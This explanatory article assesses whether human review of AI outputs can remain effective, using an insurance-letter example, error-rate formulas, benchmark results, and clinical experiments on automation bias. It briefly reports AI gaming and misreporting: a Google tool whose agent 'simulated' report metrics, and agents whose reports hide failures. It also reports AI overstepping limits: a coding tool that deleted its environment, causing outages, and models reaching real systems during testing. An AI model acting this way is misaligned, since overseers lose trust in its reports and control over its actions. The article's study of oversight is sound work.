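# Whether human monitoring of AI outputs remains viable as AI improves

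## What does keeping a human in the loop mean?

Human monitoring of AI outputs means having people check what an AI system writes, decides or does, before or after it takes effect. Companies, hospitals and public offices that use AI often promise this, usually with the phrase "a human in the loop", and some laws require it. The phrase covers several different arrangements, and whether monitoring can last as AI improves depends a good deal on which one an organisation means.

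When a customer writes to an insurer about a claim, for example, an AI system might read the file and draft a reply, which a clerk in the claims office then approves or corrects. Most drafts are fine, but the clerk's job is to stop the occasional one that gives the wrong amount, cites a clause that is not in the customer's policy, or refuses a claim that the insurer ought to pay.

### In, on and over the loop

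A human is in the loop when a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. For example, an insurer might use AI to write letters but require a clerk to approve each one before it is sent. If the software instead sends each letter after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it, the clerk is a human on the loop, meaning that the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. A human over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results. At the insurer, this could be a manager who writes rules for the system (no refusals, no offers above £500) and checks the complaint figures once a month, while nobody reviews individual letters.

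Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that replacing an approval button with a ten-minute delay is a change of kind, though it looks small on the screen. A person in the loop is a "gate", without whom the process produces nothing. A person on the loop is a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs by default. When the clerk goes to lunch, the letters pile up if the clerk is a gate and go out unread if the clerk is a switch.

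A mandatory sign-off therefore keeps the clerk in the loop even if the clerk reads nothing, because "in the loop" describes a position in the process. For this reason, Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people who are prepared and placed to notice trouble and intervene. They think a good switch for intervening may protect the public better than a mandatory sign-off given by habit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their view that a sign-off given as routine provides no oversight. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) discusses a report in which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about the "mere presence" of a human.

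One person can hold several of these positions at once. The same clerk might approve every refusal, watch routine acknowledgements go out, and help write the rules for both.

These terms are not standardised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where human responses help train the model. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop". The European Union's 2019 terms, as summarised in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), include a "human in command" who holds ultimate authority over the system, which is close to "over the loop" as used here. Baum and Laux have no separate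 "over" category and count rule-setting as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop.

Some researchers would rather drop the metaphor. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that a typical definition, which asks only for human input "at some level", is too vague to mean anything. That criticism is fair when the phrase is used alone, but weaker once an organisation states who must do what before which output takes effect. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, ask for roughly that kind of statement, one that specifies which loop and which human. In their example, a customer-service chatbot that tells people where to find a form needs only periodic oversight, while approving a reimbursement may need a person in the loop.

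Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, described starting with a person in the loop and gradually releasing that person as confidence in the system grows.

### Where a person can check

The clerk sees only a finished letter, but a person overseeing an AI agent can check its work at more points. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose the insurer lets an agent handle the whole claim, from reading the file and working out the sum to writing to the customer and booking the payment. A person could check the plan before anything happens, each action as it comes up, the finished output, or the outcome weeks later, when a customer appeals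 or the money turns out to have gone to the wrong account.

People who work with agents use several of these points. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the findings describe keen users with good resources.

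Checking a plan takes little effort because a plan is short. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that lays out a coding agent's assumptions, decisions and criteria for accepting the work before the user authorises anything, then keeps the accepted plan next to the evidence that comes back. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that for complex cases reviewers should edit the plan instead of merely accepting or rejecting it. This check is limited because an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers nevertheless treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do.

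Checking each action usually means sorting the actions first, because most are harmless. In the tool that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The tool asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and doesn't ask before one that never is, such as scrolling a page. For actions that are sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether the user needs to approve. IMDA includes sending communications among the irreversible actions that should require approval, along with permanent deletion and payments, so under its guidance the clerk's letter would need approval.

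A check of the finished output can miss what an agent did to produce it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Whatever the exact percentage, an agent can read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the code, or alter a customer's bank details before writing a perfect letter.

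Checks on outcomes come too late to change the case being checked. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* read the logs of conversations between students and an AI system and give feedback on the AI's answers. By then the student already has the answer, so the feedback can only improve later ones. A delayed check can still come in time if the output is held until the check is done. For example, if the insurer holds the day's letters until the clerk reviews them as a batch at five o'clock, the clerk can still stop a bad one.

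### How the reviewer's task grew

What human reviewers check has changed a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues describe older systems in which the reviewer looked at one output, such as a prediction or a risk score, and asked whether it was correct. A typical example is a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, explains that this was workable because the tool had a known accuracy on a well-defined task, and the human did not need to check its workings, only decide whether the score made sense given everything else about the case.

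Generative AI produces pages of text or code instead of a score, often with no single right answer to compare them against. The text can also contain hallucinations, which are fabrications presented as fact. Our clerk now has to check the letter's sum, clause, dates and tone, and notice what it leaves out. Agents also produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them. They may edit or delete files silently, and their own reports may hide failures.

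The policing paper concludes from this that promising both human oversight and savings is "incoherent". It argues that general-purpose AI automates the very analysis a human would need to check it, so an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. The paper offers no measurements to support this argument, which also seems too strong for the clerk, who can compare a sum with a policy schedule in much less time than it takes to write the letter. The argument is hard to rebut where checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work.

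### Counting what gets through

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble amid a lot of normal activity. The person can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, and judging how well any of these arrangements works requires measuring the two failures separately.

Coverage (c) is the share of outputs that a reviewer looks at. The detection rate (d) is the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches, and the rest is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. If e is the AI's own error rate, then the residual error rate r, the share of outputs that are wrong and still get through after review, is

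r = e(1 − c × d)

Review removes an error only if the letter containing it reaches the clerk, which happens with probability c, and the clerk then spots it, which happens with probability d. Review therefore removes a share c × d of the errors.

Suppose the system drafts 10,000 letters and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. If the clerk's office reviews every letter and catches 60% of the errors, it stops 120 wrong letters and lets 80 through. If it reviews only a quarter of the letters, with the same detection rate, it sees 50 of the wrong ones, stops 30, and lets 170 through. The table adds two cases in which the detection rate also changes.

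| Coverage | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors let through | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 120 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 60% | 30 | 170 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 90% | 45 | 155 | 1.55% |

The share of errors that human review catches depends only on coverage (the share of outputs reviewed) multiplied by detection (the share of errors noticed in those outputs), so a hurried look at everything can do slightly worse than a careful look at a quarter. We need evidence beyond this formula to know whether people really become that careless when they review everything.

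It also assumes that the office picks letters for review at random and that reviewers add no errors of their own. An office that sends refusals and large payments to the clerk first may do better. If that quarter of the letters holds half of the errors, a 60% detection rate stops 60 of them and leaves 140. Reviewers can also add errors. Under full review, a 1% false alarm rate means that the clerks reject or change 98 of the 9,800 correct letters. If all 98 became wrong, 178 wrong letters would go out, against 200 with no review at all. That is the worst case, since many false alarms only waste time, but it shows why a detection rate alone is not enough to judge how well review works.

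The residual error rate counts a misspelt name and a wrongly refused claim equally, so an organisation has to weigh severity separately. The rate also describes checks made before a letter takes effect. A manager over the loop doesn't read individual letters, so their coverage is zero and they can reduce harm only by lowering e, for instance with better rules.

### Three tests of viability

Human monitoring is viable for a given use of AI if reviewers catch errors, can cover the volume of outputs at an acceptable cost, and can judge the work.

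The main measure of how well a person catches errors is the detection rate, though false alarms also matter. A clerk may know the rules and still pass a bad letter because of tiredness or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself. Gaube and colleagues add that noticing a fault is of little use to someone who lacks the authority or time to act on it. For example, a clerk may spot a wrong sum but be unable to hold the letter.

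The volume of decisions limits what share of them an organisation can have people review. The ride-hailing company Grab told the PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If each took a person ten seconds to review, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at once, for decisions that seldom do much harm when they go wrong. Grab chose not to have people approve each allocation, but to keep reviewing the model's performance. IMDA likewise calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

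A reviewer who pays attention may still be unable to judge the output. IMDA gives the example of a person who has an agent write software from plain-language requests but lacks the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is robust. More time or fewer files would help a tired clerk but not this person. Lack of expertise also makes it harder to measure how well reviewers catch errors, because somebody has to know which outputs are wrong before anyone can calculate a detection rate. If nobody knows, an office that finds no errors cannot tell whether the AI made none or the reviewers missed them all.

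## What goes wrong when AI output is used unchecked?

If nobody reviews the output, the residual error rate is the AI's own error rate. An insurer could do without the clerk if that rate were low enough for the letters it sends. The best systems of late 2026 have low error rates on many tasks, but they also fail in unexpected places, usually with no sign of uncertainty in the output, and one mistake can spread a long way before anyone notices. Unchecked use is therefore still too risky for work with serious consequences.

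### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers, who all work at Google, wrote each original question to test a single skill, and kept it only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants, changing the names, clause order or picture layout but not the task, and kept only those that some model had failed. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a blank notepad. If fewer than three of them solved it, the researchers threw out the question and its variants. They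 also removed many questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. That left 136 families of four questions each.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

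Yet all five models got at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every family. Kelly and colleagues call the share of families with at least one correct answer the model's ceiling, and the share with all 16 correct its floor. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling and don't show the floor, although an organisation that wants to use a model unsupervised depends on the floor. Models with similar scores on a single try can have very different floors. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the floor.

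The researchers picked questions that models had got wrong, so 2% to 4% is not the error rate to expect on everyday work. The models also had no search or code tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text-only families, the nine best models had floors of 83% to 97%. An insurer whose AI drafts letters from typed policies can therefore expect fewer errors than one whose AI counts dents in car photographs.

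However, the headline scores come from expensive settings. When GPT-6.2 Astra ran with low reasoning effort, which means less computation before each answer, its floor fell from 92% to 74%, though a few other models lost almost nothing. The small, fast Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a floor of 19% even at high effort. An office sending 10,000 letters may well be tempted to use a cheaper model or setting.

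The wrong answers were also easy to overlook. In about 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Failed answers from OpenAI's models included an expression of doubt in only 7% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. These labels are approximate because an AI judge assigned them, but an office that relies on such warnings to catch mistakes will miss most of them.

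Asking the same question again is an easy way to catch errors that vary from one try to the next. Across the models, though, about half of the shortfall at the floor came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were consistent in this way, so asking it again after a mistake would probably produce another wrong answer. It was right on four out of four tries for 97.5% of questions, and on at least one of four for only 97.9%.

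### How small error rates compound

An AI agent that handles a whole claim takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and all n steps must succeed, the chance of success is pⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61% if each step is 99% reliable and about 95% if each is 99.9% reliable.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
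|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The agent would have to succeed at about 99.98% of its steps to complete 99% of 50-step claims without a mistake. Few organisations could even measure that rate, since it amounts to one error in 5,000 steps.

Real errors are not independent, however. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries in the Google test, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. For an insurer, similar clustering could mean that most claims are processed correctly while one type, perhaps those with handwritten receipts, goes wrong nearly every time. Most customers would then face fewer errors than the formula predicts, but people with handwritten receipts would face many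 more.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but agents can notice and fix some of their own. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong but the agent fixes nine in ten of those mistakes before they do harm. The effective error rate is then 0.1% per step, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%.

Whether an agent can do this depends mostly on whether it gets a signal when a step fails. In programming, a failed test or an error message often provides one. In mathematics, a proof checker (a program that rejects any invalid step) does so almost perfectly. This is part of why AI could produce a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in September 2026, even though the solution took far more than 50 steps. But an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account gets the same confirmation message as if the account were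 right, and even if it discovers the mistake a few steps later, the money has gone.

Kelly and colleagues also cite 2026 research in which agents' overall accuracy improved faster than their consistency between runs and their robustness to small changes in the task. Self-repair evidently helps, but an organisation shouldn't assume that it improves as fast as agents' other abilities.

### How much human help AI coding still gets at Google

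Software is a favourable case for leaving AI unsupervised, because programs can be tested automatically and the people who use coding agents tend to know what they are doing. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, October 2026) describes an unattended 11-hour run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up one of the company's own software tools. The tool had nearly 17,000 automated tests. The run cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

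Google's engineers shipped two of the optimisations and rejected four in review. A rejected change isn't necessarily broken, since reviewers also turn down working code that would be hard to maintain. Still, even this launch post, about a task the model's makers chose, describes four rejected changes that could have gone in alongside the two good ones if nobody had reviewed them.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and finds that humans remain involved even as AI takes over parts of the work.

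The 88% figure shows that one of the best-equipped AI developers in the world, working with its own models, had not reached the point of leaving them to work on their own. Steering includes telling the AI what to build, which a person would have to do even for a flawless programmer, so the AI did not necessarily get 88% of changes wrong. The other 12% may not have been safe to use unread, because a change written without human help can still get a human review before release.

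The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much code is used unchecked, since AI could write all of it and people could still review it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with human developers reviewing the result.

Google DeepMind's position may also be changing quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next systems. A person could still steer most changes with that kind of help, so the interview doesn't contradict the October figure, but it suggests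 the figure may soon be out of date.

### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of the checkout, their account details and product prices. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company devoted the following Tuesday's weekly retail technology meeting to finding out why the site kept breaking.

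Accounts of the cause differ. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the meeting a routine weekly review.

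In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the systems behind Amazon's online shop, had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* cites a *Financial Times* report on a briefing note, which said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, so it remains in dispute whether the sign-off rule ever took effect.

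If Amazon's version is right, the outage is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code. In that account, an engineer acted on an AI agent's advice without checking it. A more capable model might have given the same advice, because the wiki page it drew on was outdated. The reported sign-off rule might not have helped either. A change that an engineer makes by hand after reading an agent's suggestion might not count as "AI-assisted", and even if it did, the senior engineer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the error.

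Two smaller outages at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 are closer to cases of AI acting unsupervised. According to PC Gamer, several reports attribute them to an AI coding tool that had permission to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon called both outages extremely limited, and it has tended to describe such failures as access problems. This is reasonable, since an agent without permission to delete something can't delete it, even if no one is watching. But access limits can also fail. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during testing.

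### People make mistakes too

People also miscount mugs and follow outdated wikis, so an organisation that demands perfection from AI may keep a worse process out of habit. In the Google test, people answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. They had one try each and saw none of the variants, so their worst-case score is unknown. AI systems already outperform physicians at diagnosing some kinds of simulated cases.

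Unchecked AI output should therefore be compared with the output of the human process it would replace, including any checks that process already has. The comparison should account for the cost of errors as well as their number. Suppose clerks working unaided get 3% of letters wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong. If the clerks' errors are mostly misspelt names and cost £40 each to put right on average, while the AI's are mostly wrong sums and cost £100 each, then errors cost £1.20 per letter with the clerks and £2 with the AI.

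People and AI models seem to make different kinds of mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that the task categories hardest for people tended to be easy for models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects and to read text in images. An office used to checking its clerks' reasoning may therefore have no procedure for catching a misread receipt.

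Not all errors can be reversed. A wrong opening time on a website takes a minute to correct, but a customer whose valid claim is refused may give up and never come back to have the mistake corrected.

The harm from an error also depends on how soon it is noticed. Suppose the AI misreads one clause and gets five letters wrong every working day. If a customer calls the next morning, the insurer has only a handful of letters to correct, but if the first appeal arrives after six weeks, it has 150. A clerk who misread the clause would get only their own letters wrong, and a colleague might read it correctly, whereas every copy of the AI is likely to misread it in the same way.

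Fabrications can stay hidden for a long time because they look real. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes a screenshot in which an employee asks an internal tool called Jetski where the metrics in its report came from. The tool replied that a secondary agent had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems. The fabrication came to light only because the employee asked. The screenshot was shared as a joke among colleagues and doesn't show how often this happens.

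Lawyers have had the same trouble with invented court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The model was primitive by today's standards, so the case is no guide to current error rates. But it does show that skipping a quick check can be expensive, since looking up a citation takes only a minute or two.

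An AI's work may be worth reviewing even if the AI beats the unaided clerk on every measure. In the earlier example, full review cut wrong letters from 2% to 0.8%. The insurer has to decide whether that reduction is worth the reviewers' wages, and it probably is for letters that settle large claims.

### Where unchecked use is already reasonable

For plenty of work, this comparison favours using AI output unchecked. If an AI sorts the insurer's incoming post and sends a letter to the wrong department, somebody there forwards it. Rough transcripts of internal meetings, prototype software that never touches customer data, and searches that find documents for a person to read are also fine unchecked. So are Grab's trip allocations, since a poor match wastes only a few minutes. In all these cases, errors do little harm, are easy to undo and show up quickly.

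Work can also need less human review when a machine checks it. Once a proof checker has accepted a long formal proof, nobody needs to read it line by line, although a person should still read the theorem to check that it is the one they wanted. Ordinary software tests give weaker protection because they catch only what their writers thought to test. Google's engineers had nearly 17,000 tests and still found reasons to reject four changes.

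The insurer could reasonably let its AI acknowledge claims and tell customers which form to use, with a manager checking the complaint figures each month. A clerk should review refusals and large payments before they go out. It is harder to decide how much checking a letter asking for more documents needs. The letter looks harmless and is simple to correct, but if the documents were already in the file, the customer may lose three weeks finding them again and would have no way of knowing that the request was a mistake.

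## How often do reviewers catch AI errors?

In recent experiments where researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong, reviewers caught from 16% to 82% of the errors. They did well when the mistake was visible on the page, and badly when the output read smoothly and only expert judgement could expose the mistake. Experience and training helped less than one might expect, and how the output is laid out for checking may matter more.

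### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose the insurer's AI drafts a letter offering a customer £640 for a damaged laptop. A clerk who approves the figure because the system calculated it, without opening the policy, shows automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Approving the £640 is an error of commission if the policy contradicts that figure. Overlooking a forged receipt because the AI didn't flag it is an error of omission.

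Anchoring affects even people who do check, because the first figure they see pulls their own estimate towards it. A clerk who sees the AI value a stained carpet at £900 might study the photographs, decide that this is too generous and settle on £800, but would have said £500 without the AI's figure. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes the same risk for a teacher who sees a detection tool's "AI content: 87%" before reading the essay.

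Complacency is a loss of vigilance that comes from a system's good record. After three hundred correct letters, the clerk skims the next one. In principle this gets worse as AI improves, since a better system gives its reviewers fewer reasons to stay alert. (Approval fatigue is different, because it comes from the number of requests and can set in even with a poor system.)

In all three cases the clerk sends the same wrong letter, so counting missed errors in an experiment seldom reveals which cause was responsible. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding the AI's figure until the clerk has written one down should weaken anchoring, but a complacent clerk can still write down a careless figure.

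### Evidence from hospitals and clinics

Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. Specialists have already agreed on the answers to many medical cases, so researchers can plant AI suggestions they know are wrong. They can also recruit from a large pool of qualified people, and the profession is used to randomised trials. Few other fields have all of these advantages. For example, there is no reference set of insurance letters with agreed correct answers.

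*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known early study, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced readers graded correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

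The radiologists in that experiment were following bad advice from the AI. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose work Sánchez also reviews, tested what happens when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Sánchez treats both results as signs that readers are susceptible to AI errors, not as estimates for a real clinic, because the researchers made AI errors far more common than they are in practice.

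*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent test, which examined whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in supervised training and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using the audio, two visual displays of each recording and an AI recommendation. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

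In fact, the researchers had set the AI's answers. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In that final set, they also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, participants rejected 58% of its wrong answers, compared with the 50% they would have rejected by guessing at random.

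Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same through all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. But they increasingly gave up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%. The AI's accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero, but average trust in it fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

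### Two standards of success

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard. Schlicker and colleagues propose two for human oversight. One requires people and AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do no worse than people working unaided.

In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that scored 90% alone, so they fell short of the first standard. Making a good AI's results worse is itself a problem. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than unaided people, so they never met both standards at once.

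The two standards suit different decisions. An insurer that already sends AI letters unread and is considering hiring a reviewer should ask whether the reviewer improves on the AI. If the insurer has always used clerks, it should ask whether they do worse once the AI drafts for them. The first standard is also very easy to meet when the AI is bad enough. If the AI is always wrong, a reviewer only has to be right occasionally to improve on it.

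Still, even in the last block, the participants caught more than half of the wrong answers from a system they had been told was 96% accurate. A hospital whose AI failed this badly would do much better with these doctors reviewing the AI's answers than with no review, but it would do better still to switch the AI off.

The experiment was limited to a laboratory task, with no patient to examine, no vital signs and no other clinical information. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and the AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched displays, so the researchers can't fully separate the two effects. Almost half of the participants reported no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Doctors in a clinic would have more information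 than these participants, but also less time and more distractions.

### Does training protect reviewers?

Organisations often respond to findings like these by training their reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and use their usual reference sources.

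Half of the physicians received the AI's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Physician graders who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

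Participants did not have to use the AI, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups consulted it. The study used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

As Sánchez points out, this trial had no comparison group of physicians without AI training, so the training may have helped somewhat, though evidently not enough. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, therefore goes too far in concluding from the trial that the training made no difference.

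Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study with the lowest detection rate among these experiments. Junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o wrote for simulated cases. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

### Learning from what happens next

Reviewers who miss an error in an AI's output might still discover it from the results. If the AI keeps predicting that a drug won't work for certain patients and those patients keep recovering, their doctor should eventually stop believing the prediction.

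Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians recruited online. In the first experiment, 105 of them treated 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

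The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 for both groups on the study's scale of 0 to 100. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

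The physicians judged the drug's effect almost exactly right for patients the AI had marked as poor candidates, but overrated it for the others. Their choices about whom to treat may explain why. A typical physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and could see how few of them recovered. Only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. By acting on the AI's label, the physicians lost the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

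The disease was invented, and the physicians knew only each patient's label, so they had more reason to rely on it than a doctor with a full medical history would. But the same problem exists in ordinary offices. If the insurer's AI marks some claims as suspicious and the clerks refuse them all, the insurer never finds out how many were honest, although an appeal might reveal a few.

### Which errors people notice

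The experiments so far give one detection rate for a whole task. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the rate can vary within a task. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States, not chosen for expertise, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw the table and the rules for what counted as a correct figure on the screen. The researchers had planted several kinds of error.

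*EduPanel* (2026) provides a similar breakdown for experts, who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong by two, three or four points.

| Planted error | Share caught | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as confused digits | 82% | Beck and colleagues |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | Beck and colleagues |
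| Figure that breaks the rules of the task | 31% | Beck and colleagues |
| Rating wrong by four points | 55% | *EduPanel* |
| Rating wrong by three points | 41% | *EduPanel* |
| Rating wrong by two points | 29% | *EduPanel* |

These differences are large enough to affect whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier example, 200 of the insurer's 10,000 letters were wrong. If they all contained mistyped sums and clerks caught 82% of them, 36 wrong letters would go out under full review. If the errors were misapplied rules and clerks caught 31%, 138 would. An organisation that measures its detection rate with typing errors will therefore overestimate how many misapplied rules its reviewers catch.

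The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI.

People without the relevant knowledge also raise false alarms. One figure in the emissions experiment was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted the figure.

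Beck and colleagues also offered half of their participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the most accurate tenth. This made no meaningful difference, though a larger bonus might. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work gave them a reason to accept figures. They rejected fewer, both wrong and right, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

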